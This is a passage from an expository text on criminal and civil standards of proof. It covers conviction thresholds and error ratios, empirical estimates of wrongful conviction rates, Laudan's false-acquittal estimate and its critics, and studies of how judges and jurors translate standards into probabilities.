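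A threshold marks the weakest case on which a jury will convict, but other cases may be much stronger or weaker. If juries convict n people who each have a probability of guilt p, about n × (1 − p) of them will be innocent. If juries acquit them instead, about n × p guilty people will go free. To predict a court's errors, we therefore need to know how many defendants there are at each probability of guilt.

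### The same threshold in different courts

Suppose that Pool A and Pool B each contain 1,000 defendants. Suppose also that the jury's probabilities are accurate, so that 95 per cent of the people it places at 0.95 really are guilty. A threshold of 0.91 then gives these results:

| Defendants | Verdict | False convictions | False acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A: 800 at 0.95 | Convict | 40 | 0 |
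| Pool A: 100 at 0.85 | Acquit | 0 | 85 |
| Pool A: 100 at 0.30 | Acquit | 0 | 30 |
| **Pool A total** | | **40** | **115** |
| Pool B: 500 at 0.995 | Convict | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pool B: 500 at 0.90 | Acquit | 0 | 450 |
| **Pool B total** | | **2.5** | **450** |

Pool A has fewer than three false acquittals for each false conviction, and Pool B has 180. In another pool, with 900 defendants at 0.95 and 100 at 0.05, the jury would convict 45 innocent people and acquit only 5 guilty ones. All of these juries use the same threshold and reason correctly, so their error ratios differ only because they hear different cases.

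The court could reach exactly ten to one in Pool A only by abandoning its threshold. It would have to acquit about 197 of the 800 defendants at 0.95, perhaps by lottery. That would free 187 guilty people to spare 10 innocent ones, which is a worse outcome even for someone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. In Pool B, it would have to convict about 224 of the defendants at 0.90, including 22 innocent ones, although the evidence against them falls short of the threshold. DeKay concludes that the problem is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not using a probability threshold.

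Some critics thought Harlan had made this mistake in *Winship*, but DeKay defends him. Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, which is true of any fixed set of cases. He did not say that the criminal standard would or should produce more false acquittals than false convictions.

### Fewer errors or less harm

If the jury in Pool A lowered its threshold to 0.5, it would also convict the 100 people at 0.85. False convictions would rise from 40 to 55 and false acquittals would fall from 115 to 30, so total errors would fall from 155 to 85. No other threshold gives a lower total, because convicting someone is less likely to be a mistake than acquitting them whenever they are more likely to be guilty than innocent. Convicting everyone would produce 125 errors, all false convictions.

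This is an argument for the balance of probabilities in civil cases, where the two errors are about equally bad. In criminal cases, the total number of errors is a poor guide. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a threshold of 0.91 produces 515 units of harm (400 from false convictions and 115 from false acquittals), while a threshold of 0.5 produces 580 (550 and 30). The higher threshold leads to 70 more errors overall but 15 fewer convictions of innocent people.

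These results hold only if the jury's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the jury is overconfident, and only 85 per cent of the 800 people to whom it gives a 0.95 probability of guilt are guilty. It will convict 120 innocent people instead of 40. With a threshold of 0.91, it should have acquitted the whole group, but it convicts them because its own estimate is above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would not change these verdicts.

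### How often courts convict innocent people

By July 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations, a project run by three American universities, had recorded 3,711 exonerations in the United States since 1989. Its annual report for 2025, which Levy's blog post *April 14* (2026) reprints in part, lists 97 exonerations for that year, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The 2025 total will rise as the registry learns of more cases. The registry first counted 147 for 2024 and has since found 11 more.

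These totals do not show whether courts are becoming more accurate. An exoneration usually comes many years after the conviction, and only if someone investigates. In 2022 the registry recorded 99 drug exonerations in Cook County, Illinois, most of them because a Chicago police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. One investigation into a group of officers can change the national figure. To estimate an error rate, researchers need a defined set of convictions and a way to find the mistakes among them.

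In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Gross, O'Brien and colleagues chose to study a group whose cases lawyers examine unusually closely. San Quentin News, a prison newspaper, reports that of the 7,482 people American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6 per cent) had been exonerated. Another 2,675 had left death row without exoneration, most of them for a life sentence. Because the chance of exoneration drops sharply once a prisoner no longer faces execution, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Here it counted each person only while he or she was under threat of execution. They estimated that at least 4.1 per cent would be exonerated if everyone stayed on death row indefinitely.

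Gross and colleagues call this estimate conservative, and some innocent prisoners will never find the evidence to clear themselves, however long they have. The estimate applies only to death sentences, which are a tiny share of all sentences. National Geographic points out that jurors who have some doubt about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death, so the estimate may be too low for other murder convictions.

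DNA testing of old evidence can identify likely wrongful convictions even if nobody contested them. Virginia destroyed most of its forensic evidence from the 1970s and 1980s, but Mary Jane Burton, a laboratory scientist, and the people she trained had attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. Decades later the state tested this material whether or not the prisoner had claimed innocence. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017) examined 430 of these convictions that involved a sexual assault. The tests gave a usable result in 231 cases, and in 29 of those (12.6 per cent) the result supported a claim of wrongful conviction. After adjusting for differences between the cases with and without a usable result, the paper estimated a rate of 11.6 per cent.

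The absence of a man's DNA does not always clear him. In one case, court records showed that a co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both men took part in the rape. The convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time. The researchers decided that the DNA result did not support exoneration, and they reclassified 14 cases in this way after reading court files. Walsh and colleagues say that 11.6 per cent may be an upper bound, because even after this review some of the 29 convictions could have been correct. The figure also covers only sexual assaults in one state before DNA testing existed, and a court today would have the test result before trial.

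For less serious crimes, researchers have little physical evidence to retest, so Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway, in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (2018), used an anonymous questionnaire. They gave it to people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, nearly 3,000 in all according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. About a third said their conviction was wrongful in some way, often because of a procedural fault, but only 8 per cent said they had nothing to do with the crime. The researchers reduced this to 6 per cent after checking how consistent and plausible the answers were.

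They regard 6 per cent as an upper bound, since a guilty prisoner can give a consistent set of false answers. The figure ranged from 2 per cent for drunk driving to 40 per cent for rape, where the dispute is often about consent, which a DNA test cannot settle. Surprisingly, two thirds of the prisoners said their convictions were correct. The survey would have been useless if prisoners routinely claimed innocence whenever they could.

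Other researchers have compared juries' verdicts with the opinions of the judges who presided over the same trials. Loeffler and colleagues report estimates of false convictions as high as 10 per cent from these studies. The method assumes that judges are more accurate than juries, which nobody has tested directly, and it cannot detect a mistake that judge and jury share. It also leaves out people who plead guilty, and jury trials produce only about 4 per cent of felony convictions in the United States.

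These estimates apply to such different groups that averaging them would make little sense. The legal scholar Michael Risinger, who estimated a rate of wrongful convictions of 3.3 to 5 per cent in capital cases of rape and murder, thinks a single rate for the whole system would be nearly useless because the risk varies so much between crimes. The rates also don't show what threshold juries use. The juries in Pool A and Pool B both apply a threshold of 0.91, but 5 per cent of the people convicted in Pool A are innocent, compared with 0.5 per cent in Pool B.

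### Why false acquittals are harder to count

Researchers discover most false convictions through new evidence, but hardly anyone looks for new evidence after an acquittal. The American rule against double jeopardy bars a second trial, so the police and prosecutors have little reason to keep investigating. Findley notes in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* (2018) that even one exoneration typically takes nine to fourteen years and a great deal of work and luck. Nobody makes a comparable effort to prove that an acquitted person was guilty. Laudan, the philosopher who wants a lower standard of proof for repeat offenders, replies that false acquittals stay hidden mainly because few people care about them.

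It is also unclear which acquittals to count as wrongful. A jury may believe that the defendant broke the law and acquit anyway, because it thinks the law is unjust or wants to rebuke the prosecutor. Laudan would call this a false acquittal, while Findley considers it a proper use of the jury's power.

The best-known evidence comes from *The American Jury* (1966), in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that juries had tried. In about 17 per cent of the trials, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. If juries acquitted in about a third of all trials, these cases would make up roughly half of the acquittals. In 2 per cent of these disagreements, the judge had important evidence that the jury lacked. In most of the others, judge and jury weighed the same evidence differently or the jury had some sympathy with the defendant. The judges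 may have been right more often than the juries, but Kalven and Zeisel had no independent way to check.

### Laudan's estimate of false acquittals

Laudan nevertheless tried to estimate the number of false acquittals. Dei Vecchi reconstructs his argument in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*. The argument concerns about 45,000 American trials for violent crimes in 2008, roughly 15,000 of which ended in acquittal.

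Laudan argues that prosecutors would not usually go to trial unless they expected to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so most acquitted defendants probably looked guilty, even if the evidence fell short. He also cites Scotland, where juries could acquit with a verdict of either "not guilty" or "not proven". In the mid-2000s, 71 per cent of the people acquitted of homicide there received "not proven", which Laudan takes to mean that the jury thought the defendant probably committed the crime.

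Laudan's third source is Kalven and Zeisel's study, in which judges described only 5 per cent of cases as clear acquittals. Five per cent of 45,000 is 2,250, which is 15 per cent of the 15,000 acquittals in 2008. He infers that the other 85 per cent were close cases in which the defendant was probably guilty. He concludes from the Scottish and American figures together that at least 75 per cent of the acquittals, or about 11,200, were false.

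Laudan puts the rate of false convictions at about 3 per cent, or 900 of the 30,000 convictions in the same trials. That gives about twelve false acquittals for each false conviction, before he adds guilty people whose charges prosecutors dropped. But if the rate were 11.6 per cent, as in the Virginia study, there would be about 3,500 false convictions and the ratio would be closer to three to one.

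### Objections to the data

Nobody has established that Scottish juries used "not proven" in the way Laudan supposes. Dei Vecchi suggests that some jurors may have reserved "not guilty" for defendants whose innocence they considered established, and used "not proven" for everyone else they acquitted, including people against whom there was almost no evidence. He acknowledges that a 2019 study for the Scottish Government gave Laudan's reading some support, though it found that jurors understood the verdict inconsistently. Laudan also applies the Scottish figures to American trials in 2008, along with answers that American judges gave half a century earlier, without showing that the cases are alike.

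Findley objects to treating a judge's impression of guilt as proof of guilt. In nearly every case that later ended in exoneration, the evidence had convinced a prosecutor, a judge and a jury. A judge who thinks an acquitted defendant was guilty may be making the same mistake.

Even if the impressions were accurate, Laudan's way of counting would be wrong, because it treats everyone who is probably guilty as guilty and everyone else as innocent. In Pool A, the jury acquits 100 people who are probably guilty, of whom 85 are guilty, and 100 who are probably innocent, of whom 30 are guilty. Laudan's method would give 100 false acquittals instead of 115. For other pools, it would give too many.

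Dei Vecchi's main criticism is that Laudan has no suitable grounds for the number of false acquittals he gives, or for blaming them on the standard of proof. He starts from an apparent inconsistency. Laudan has long argued that "beyond reasonable doubt" is not a genuine standard, because it refers to how confident jurors feel, and jurors can feel confident for bad reasons. Yet he also says that the standard is too high, and he relies on the confidence of judges and jurors to show how many guilty people it frees. Laudan could reply that juries acquit too often whatever they take the phrase to mean, but he would then need other evidence that the people they acquitted were guilty.

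### Objections to the weighing of harms

Laudan argues that each false acquittal for a violent crime causes 1.2 harms, because people who have committed one violent crime go on to commit 1.2 more on average. He counts 2.2 harms for a false conviction, adding one harm to the innocent prisoner to the 1.2 crimes the real offender will commit while free. The ratio is a little under 2 to 1, and according to Findley, Laudan wants the number of false acquittals per false conviction to move towards it. This is the confusion DeKay described, because a 2.2 to 1.2 ratio of harms implies a threshold of about 0.65 but doesn't imply any particular ratio of errors.

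The 2.2 is also doubtful. If a court acquits an innocent defendant, the real offender is still free, so a false conviction is responsible for the 1.2 later crimes only if an acquittal would have led the police to catch that person. Otherwise, a false conviction causes only one harm. The ratio of harms then becomes 1 to 1.2 and the threshold falls to 0.45, so courts would convict some people who are probably innocent. This result is absurd, probably because Laudan greatly undervalues the harm to the prisoner. He counts years in prison for something one did not do as a single harm, equal to one violent crime of average seriousness. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner, whom Dei Vecchi quotes, finds even thresholds of 56 to 67 per cent implausibly low and blames Laudan's estimates of the consequences.

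Findley would reject the calculation even if the numbers were right. He thinks it is worse for the state to deliberately imprison an innocent person than to fail to prevent a crime that someone else chooses to commit. Cassell (2018), in *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, also opposes Laudan's proposal, but not for this reason. According to Findley, Cassell believes that modern governments also have a special responsibility to protect people from crime. Findley answers that doctors also have a special duty to treat patients, but must first avoid harming them. The analogy is limited because doctors accept some risk of harm whenever they operate.

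Cassell himself objects that the proposal is unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's precedents and that Laudan has no convincing way to compare the two harms. He suggests putting violent offenders on long periods of parole after prison. If the police arrested them for a new crime, the state could send them back to prison for violating parole, which requires less proof than a new conviction. This would avoid the constitutional problem but wouldn't address Koppl's worry that the police will blame unsolved crimes on people who are easy to punish.

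### Reducing both kinds of error

When the evidence stays the same, changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. Suppose the jury in Pool A also sees the result of a test that is positive for 99 per cent of guilty people and 2 per cent of innocent people, and that the test's errors are independent of the other evidence. With the threshold still at 0.91, the jury convicts everyone who tests positive and acquits everyone who tests negative. False convictions fall from 40 to 2.5, and false acquittals from 115 to about 9.

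A weaker test may reduce mainly one kind of error. If the test is positive for 90 per cent of guilty people and 10 per cent of innocent ones, false convictions fall to 5.5, but false acquittals hardly change, at 114.5. The test strengthens the case against some guilty defendants, but its false negatives create doubt about others whom the jury would have convicted. The court could then lower its threshold to 0.75, which would give 12.5 false convictions and 87.5 false acquittals, both lower than without the test.

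In Virginia, DNA testing supported a claim of wrongful conviction in 29 of the 231 sexual assault cases with a usable result and strengthened the case against the convicted person in 186. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory tested what they were carrying and found that it was not an illegal drug. Waiting for the results would have prevented those convictions without freeing anyone who was guilty.

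Findley thinks reformers should look for changes of this sort before they consider trading one error for another. Cassell similarly proposes that reforms should protect innocent people without reducing the number of guilty people convicted or seriously damaging other values. The two disagree about what to change. Cassell wants courts to spend less time on procedural disputes and more on whether the defendant is guilty, while Findley thinks Laudan overstates how much the existing rules favor defendants.

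Past exonerations suggest where to start in preventing wrongful convictions. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports perjury or a false accusation in 64.7 per cent of American exonerations, official misconduct in 61.6 per cent, false or misleading forensic evidence in 29 per cent and mistaken identification in 27.1 per cent. Most cases involve more than one of these problems. A better identification procedure may protect an innocent suspect and keep the police looking for the real offender. In about a third of the 2025 exonerations, however, no crime had taken place, so there was no offender to find. A laboratory test would not have helped the people on whom Watts and his officers planted drugs, because the drugs were real, and a court could have discovered the truth only by investigating the police.

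## What judges, jurors and the public take the standards to mean

The imaginary juries of Pool A and Pool B knew that their threshold was 0.91 and applied it exactly. Real jurors hear a phrase such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", and most American courts do not let judges or lawyers translate it into a percentage. Researchers have therefore studied what threshold people have in mind. Some ask people for a number. Others give people a case to decide and calculate the threshold from their verdicts. The calculated threshold is usually lower than the one people say they use.

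### The numbers judges give

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports a postal survey that asked American trial judges how probable guilt would have to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, before they would convict. The average answer was 8.9, but of the 347 judges who answered, 106 said 10 and 108 said 8 or lower. A judge who required certainty could never convict anyone, and the standard instruction in the District of Columbia tells jurors that the government need not prove guilt beyond all doubt. So the judges who answered 10 were probably expressing how seriously they take the standard rather than describing the weakest case on which they would convict.

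Later surveys covered more standards. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to the federal trial and appeals judges and Supreme Court justices, and published the answers of 195 federal judges in 1982. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Judicature, 2016) surveyed 124 trial judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers in per cent. The last column gives the standard deviation from the 2016 article, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average.

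| Standard | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | – | 30.9 | 42.1 | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | – | 45.5 | 49.7 | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | – | – | 55.3 | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | – | – | 73.4 | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 89 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 7.0 |

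(Substantial probability is a standard that some American courts use when they decide whether to hold a suspect in custody before trial.)

The average for reasonable doubt stayed close to 90 per cent for about forty years. For preponderance, the most common answer among Simon and Mahan's judges was 5.5 out of 10, but nearly a fifth of them answered 7 or more, which made the average higher than the later ones. In the 2016 article, a judge's length of service, method of appointment and usual caseload made very little difference to the answers. Its 124 judges were a convenience sample, so they may not represent American judges in general.

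On average, these judges placed probable cause less than five percentage points below preponderance of the evidence. The law treats the two standards as very different, since an officer can have probable cause to arrest someone who is more likely innocent than guilty. The District of Columbia's highest court has remarked that "probable" is a puzzling word to use in naming the lower standard. The averages alone do not establish the conclusion in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* that judges confuse the two. The answers for probable cause were three times as spread out as those for preponderance, so many judges must have put it well below 50 per cent and many others well above. This spread is also a problem because one judge may approve a search that another would find unlawful on the same facts.

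### The numbers jurors give

Simon and Mahan put the same questions to 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and to 88 sociology students. Both groups had listened to a forty-minute recording of a murder trial and discussed it in small juries. On average, the jurors put reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of 10 and preponderance of the evidence at 7.7, so they made almost no distinction between the criminal standard and the civil one. The students' averages were 8.9 and 7.6. About one juror in six put the criminal standard at 5 or lower, and more than a third put it at 10.

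If jurors decide real cases in this way, people who sue have to prove much more than the law requires, and some juries convict on evidence that most judges would find too weak. The jurors required stronger proof for murder, with an average of 8.6, than for petty larceny, with an average of 7.4, although the law applies the same standard to both. The judges' averages were 9.2 and 8.7.

The wording of the instruction may also affect the answer. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015) tested two definitions from American courts on British adults eligible for jury service. One refers to proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life, and the other to doubt that would make such a person hesitate. The average answer was 89 per cent for the "willing" version and 40 per cent for the "hesitate" one. Dhami and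 colleagues conclude that the "hesitate" version, which American courts have generally preferred, lowers the standard and makes false convictions more likely.

That conclusion is doubtful because the two groups answered different questions. One group said how much proof would make them willing to find someone guilty, and the other said how much doubt would make them hesitate. Someone who hesitates at 40 per cent doubt requires a probability of guilt of about 60 per cent. Someone who hesitates at 10 per cent doubt requires about 90 per cent, which is about as strict as the average judge, yet the experiment would record that person's standard as 10 per cent.

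The variation in the answers is easier to interpret. The standard deviation was 8 points for the "willing" version and 28 for the "hesitate" version, so people understood the second in very different ways. Individuals also accepted a range of percentages as reasonable translations of either phrase, which suggests that a juror's standard is less definite than a single number would imply. In earlier work, the same researchers found that people disagreed more about the standard when told to be "sure", the wording English judges use, than when told to be "firmly convinced" or given no definition.

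### Thresholds implied by verdicts

People may not know what threshold they use. Simon and Mahan asked some of their jurors to estimate the probability of guilt before voting. Those who then voted to convict had given an average estimate of 6.8 out of 10, so some of them evidently convicted on less than the 7.9 that the typical juror claims to need. Jurors with low standards are more likely to convict, which may explain part of the gap.

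Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, explains how to estimate a threshold from verdicts. Each participant reads a case, chooses a verdict and says how probable it is that the defendant is guilty. People who think guilt very improbable nearly always acquit, and people who think it almost certain nearly always convict. The researcher fits an S-shaped curve between these extremes, using a method called logistic regression:

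**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x**

Here x is the probability of guilt that a participant reports, p is the probability that someone who reports x will convict, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researcher finds the values of a and b that best fit the verdicts. The implied threshold is the value of x at which a participant is equally likely to convict or acquit. At that point p is 0.5, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which gives

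**threshold = −a / b**

For example, if a is −7.5 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75 per cent. Someone who reports a probability of 85 per cent will convict about 73 per cent of the time, and someone who reports 65 per cent will convict about 27 per cent of the time.

Teitcher gave 102 Americans a summary of a case in which a man allegedly stole $5,200 from his company's safe. In one version, a security guard was also found dead at the scene and the charges included manslaughter. Participants expected a much longer sentence for manslaughter, but the implied thresholds for conviction were similar, at 69 per cent for theft alone and 75 per cent with manslaughter. In a second experiment with 297 people, the judge told some participants that the defendant would receive two to six years if convicted, others seven to twenty years, and gave the rest no information about the sentence. The thresholds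 ranged from 59 to 80 per cent.

Teitcher found no reliable difference between the groups and doubts that courts need to tell jurors about the likely sentence. But each group had only about fifty people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. In the theft case, the threshold was 59 per cent when the judge did not mention a sentence and 80 per cent when the judge mentioned a long one. The 59 per cent estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 36 to 74 per cent. Participants also gave their verdict before their probability, so some may have chosen a number to justify the verdict.

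A team at Vanderbilt University used a similar method with far more people. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, gave 5,468 online participants one short scenario each. In the legal scenarios, investigators had linked the evidence to a suspect with a stated probability between 20 and 100 per cent, and the participant had to decide whether the suspect had committed the wrongdoing. Other scenarios asked for a decision about medicine, science or finance, such as whether a patient had a disorder. In a separate laboratory experiment, 72 people judged whether dots on a screen were moving together. Participants in each experiment received the preponderance standard, the reasonable doubt standard or no standard at all. These were the implied thresholds, in per cent:

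| Type of decision | No instruction | Preponderance of the evidence | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scenarios | 55.1 | 60.7 | 82.6 |
| Other scenarios | 36.1 | 52.2 | 66.1 |
| Moving dots | 51.7 | 64.8 | 71.1 |

In legal scenarios, people applied the criminal standard less strictly than the 90 per cent that judges give, and the civil standard more strictly than "more likely than not". With no instruction, they used a lower threshold than under either standard. This counts against earlier researchers' suspicion that jurors have a single intuitive threshold somewhere between the two standards and pull both towards it. People were also closer to the balance of probabilities with no instruction than when researchers explained it to them. Hartsough and colleagues suggest that the formal language of the civil instruction makes people more cautious than the law intends.

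The team also tested whether the severity of a mistake's consequences affects the threshold, as Kaplan's rule implies. They told participants what a finding against the person in the scenario would lead to, such as $10,000 or $100,000 in legal costs, or one year or ten years in prison. Other participants rated the larger consequences as clearly more severe, but increasing the severity had almost no effect on the thresholds. Participants set a higher threshold for a legal decision that would cost someone $10,000 than for a medical or financial decision that would cost $100,000.

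This result does not quite refute Kaplan's rule as a description of how people decide. As Kaplow pointed out, higher stakes can make both errors worse without changing how bad one is relative to the other. A simpler explanation is that people are generally reluctant to find against someone in a legal setting, and equally reluctant whatever the stakes. The experiment was also very different from a trial. Participants decided alone from one piece of evidence with a stated reliability, and the questions avoided the words "guilty" and "liable".

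### Whether instructions change verdicts

In 1985 Kagehiro and Stanton published experiments comparing legal definitions of the standards with numerical ones. Students decided mock trials under one of three standards: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Stricter standards led to fewer findings against the defendant when the instructions defined them as probabilities of 51, 71 and 91 per cent, but not when the instructions defined them in ordinary legal language. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro's 1990 review of this research, reports that instructions combining the legal definition with a number also had the intended effect.

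The experiments show that people who read "91 per cent" are harder to persuade than people who read "51 per cent", but they don't show that those people require a probability of 91 per cent. The findings about legal language seem to conflict with the Vanderbilt results, where the criminal standard had a threshold 22 points above the civil one even though the instructions contained no numbers.

The difference in method may explain this. Kagehiro and Stanton kept the evidence the same, so changing the standard could change the verdicts only of participants whose estimate of the probability fell between the two thresholds. If most of them thought the defendant 95 per cent likely to be responsible, raising the threshold from 61 to 83 per cent would have changed few verdicts. Hartsough and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence and had thousands of participants, so they could detect an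 effect that a smaller experiment would miss.

The wording of the instructions can also matter. Kerr and colleagues found in 1976 that students were least likely to convict when the instructions described a reasonable doubt as essentially any doubt. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) gave 480 adults, in juries of six, either one of several American definitions of reasonable doubt or no definition. The "firmly convinced" definition produced the strictest interpretation, whether the evidence was weak or strong, both before and after deliberation. But across the experiment, participants put the prosecution's burden at only 61 per cent on average, and Horowitz and Kirkpatrick worried that some definitions led people to convict on weak evidence.

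Asking jurors for a probability may affect their verdict. Before deliberation, 51 per cent of Simon and Mahan's jurors who gave their verdict first voted to convict, compared with 38 per cent of those who estimated the probability first. Among the students, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Each group had fewer than fifty people, so either difference could be due to chance, but both were in the same direction and persisted after deliberation. Estimating a probability may remind people how uncertain they are.

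### How the public compares the two errors

If Kaplan's rule describes how jurors think, their thresholds should depend on how much worse they consider a false conviction than a false acquittal. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) reports several national surveys on this question, with more than 12,000 participants in total. Most Americans rated the two errors as equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought it worse to acquit a guilty person. Only a minority agreed with Blackstone that it is worse to convict an innocent one.

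Earlier polls seemed to show much more support for Blackstone's view because they offered only two answers. In the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, 75 per cent of respondents said convicting an innocent person was worse than letting a guilty one go free, according to Bastian's *Aversion to Error*, a Criminal Legal News article on an early version of Garrett and Mitchell's study. In a 2016 international survey with a similar question, the figure was 61 per cent. When Garrett and Mitchell let people say that the errors were equally bad, 57 per cent did so in one large survey. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* gives a figure of 63 per cent across the surveys.

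A person who thinks a false conviction is slightly worse than a false acquittal may say so when forced to choose, but call the errors equally bad when that answer is available. People also tend to favour a middle option, and some who choose it may mean only that both errors are terrible. Taken literally, the answer implies that a juror should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.5, but the verdicts in the Vanderbilt and California experiments imply that most people require a considerably higher probability. The survey answer therefore cannot precisely measure how much worse a juror considers one error than the other.

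People's views about which error is worse help to predict their verdicts. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's experiments, people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals convicted 58 per cent of the time, while those who most wanted to avoid false convictions convicted 25 per cent of the time on the same evidence. The first group may have required less proof to convict, but people who worry about freeing the guilty were also more receptive to the prosecution's evidence, so they may have thought guilt more probable in the first place. An instruction about the standard of proof would not correct that, so Garrett and Mitchell recommend stricter screening of cases before trial and tighter limits on the evidence prosecutors may use.

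Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated imprisoning the innocent and leaving the guilty unpunished as equally bad. Differences appear when people have to choose which error is worse. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* reports that 52 per cent of Donald Trump's early core supporters in 2015 chose leaving the guilty unpunished, while 65 per cent of Ted Cruz's chose imprisoning the innocent. Uhl (*To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, 2023) studied answers to this forced choice in Germany and writes that the public in many countries increasingly puts punishing the guilty first.

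In a follow-up study forthcoming in the Vanderbilt Law Review, Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues had a nationally representative sample read about a burglary trial. In one version, the defence lawyer reminded the jury of Blackstone's maxim. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, where three of the four researchers work, reports that the reminder has not made conviction-prone jurors less willing to convict. The researchers also found that people's attitudes to error affected whether, as eyewitnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door at night.

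### Whether to give jurors a number

More than 90 per cent of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey opposed asking jurors to estimate a probability from which the court would determine the verdict. They said that percentages cannot capture everything that bears on guilt, and that jurors already apply the standards as judges intend. The jurors' answers about the civil standard cast doubt on the second reason.

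The law professor Laurence Tribe gave the best-known argument against using numbers in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971). He accepted that mathematics can help a court find the truth, but feared it would overwhelm evidence that is harder to measure. He also thought it wrong for jurors to convict someone while consciously accepting a stated risk that the person is innocent. The judge Richard Posner objected on more practical grounds in *United States v. Hall* (1988). He thought numerical probabilities were useful in gambling, investment and science but unlikely to help a jury. He considered telling jurors to disregard unreasonable doubts very different from asking them whether guilt is more than 75, 95 or 99 per cent probable.

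In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge had described reasonable doubt to the jury as about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The court held that reasonable doubt is inherently qualitative and that putting a number on it could lower the prosecution's burden. A threshold of 75 per cent is well below the 90 per cent that judges give on average, so the case is stronger evidence against a badly chosen number than against using numbers at all. Teitcher inferred thresholds close to 75 per cent from people who had received only a verbal instruction, and an appeal court cannot correct such a threshold when it is left unstated.

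The District of Columbia Court of Appeals voted two to one in *In re As.H.* (2004) to reverse a trial judge's finding of guilt. Three young men had robbed a woman in the street at night. The only evidence against the boy on trial was her identification of him, and she rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. Citing Simon and Mahan, the majority reasoned that very few judges, if any, would accept an 80 per cent probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that none would accept 70 per cent.

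Simon and Mahan's figures do not support this, since 31 per cent of the judges in their survey put the standard at 8 out of 10 or lower, and 8 per cent at 7 or lower. The majority also treated the witness's confidence as if it were the probability of guilt. A witness's confidence may not match her accuracy, so the trial judge had to decide how reliable she was rather than adopt her number. The result may still have been correct, since a single uncertain identification of a stranger is weak evidence. Judge Farrell, who dissented, called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold" and thought such inexact figures should not override a trial judge's assessment of a witness.

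Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that the American Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to be defined as a number. Otherwise, two juries could hear the same evidence, agree about how strong it is, and reach opposite verdicts because one requires a 70 per cent probability of guilt and the other 95. Saunders trained 130 business professionals in probability and then asked them what percentage the standard meant. Their answers ranged from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Judge Jack Weinstein found a narrower range, from 76 to 95 per cent, among the ten judges of his own federal court in New York. In a later case about a different legal standard, he defended using a percentage for the sake of uniformity but conceded that the one he chose was somewhat arbitrary.

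A numerical standard would remove only one source of unequal treatment. Jurors who share a threshold of 90 per cent can still disagree about whether the evidence reaches it, and Garrett and Mitchell's results suggest such disagreements are common. Jurors also have no practice expressing their beliefs about a crime as percentages, so one who wants to convict could report a belief of 91 per cent. But these objections also apply to verbal standards, because a juror who wants to convict can just as easily claim to be sure.

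McCauliff doubted that percentages belong in jury instructions but thought judges could use them to make their own decisions more consistent. This would suit probable cause and the other standards that judges apply without a jury, where the 2016 article found the widest disagreement. For juries, a court could put a number beside the legal definition, which Kagehiro found works better than the definition alone. The court would have to choose the number openly and defend it, and more than two fifths of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey would have thought 90 per cent too low.

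## How unlikely and serious allegations are judged

Jurors in Simon and Mahan's study wanted stronger proof of murder than of petty larceny. Judges in civil cases have often wanted stronger proof of fraud, adultery and child abuse than of less serious allegations. For much of the twentieth century, judges disagreed about whether a grave allegation had to meet a higher standard of proof or only needed stronger evidence to meet the ordinary one.

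Whether grave allegations need a higher standard of proof can decide a case. Suppose a judge has weighed everything, including how unlikely the allegation seemed at the start, and puts the probability that it is true at 65 per cent. The claim fails if grave allegations need a probability of 80 per cent, but succeeds if the standard is always the balance of probabilities, because the 65 per cent already takes the allegation's unlikelihood into account.

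### An Australian divorce

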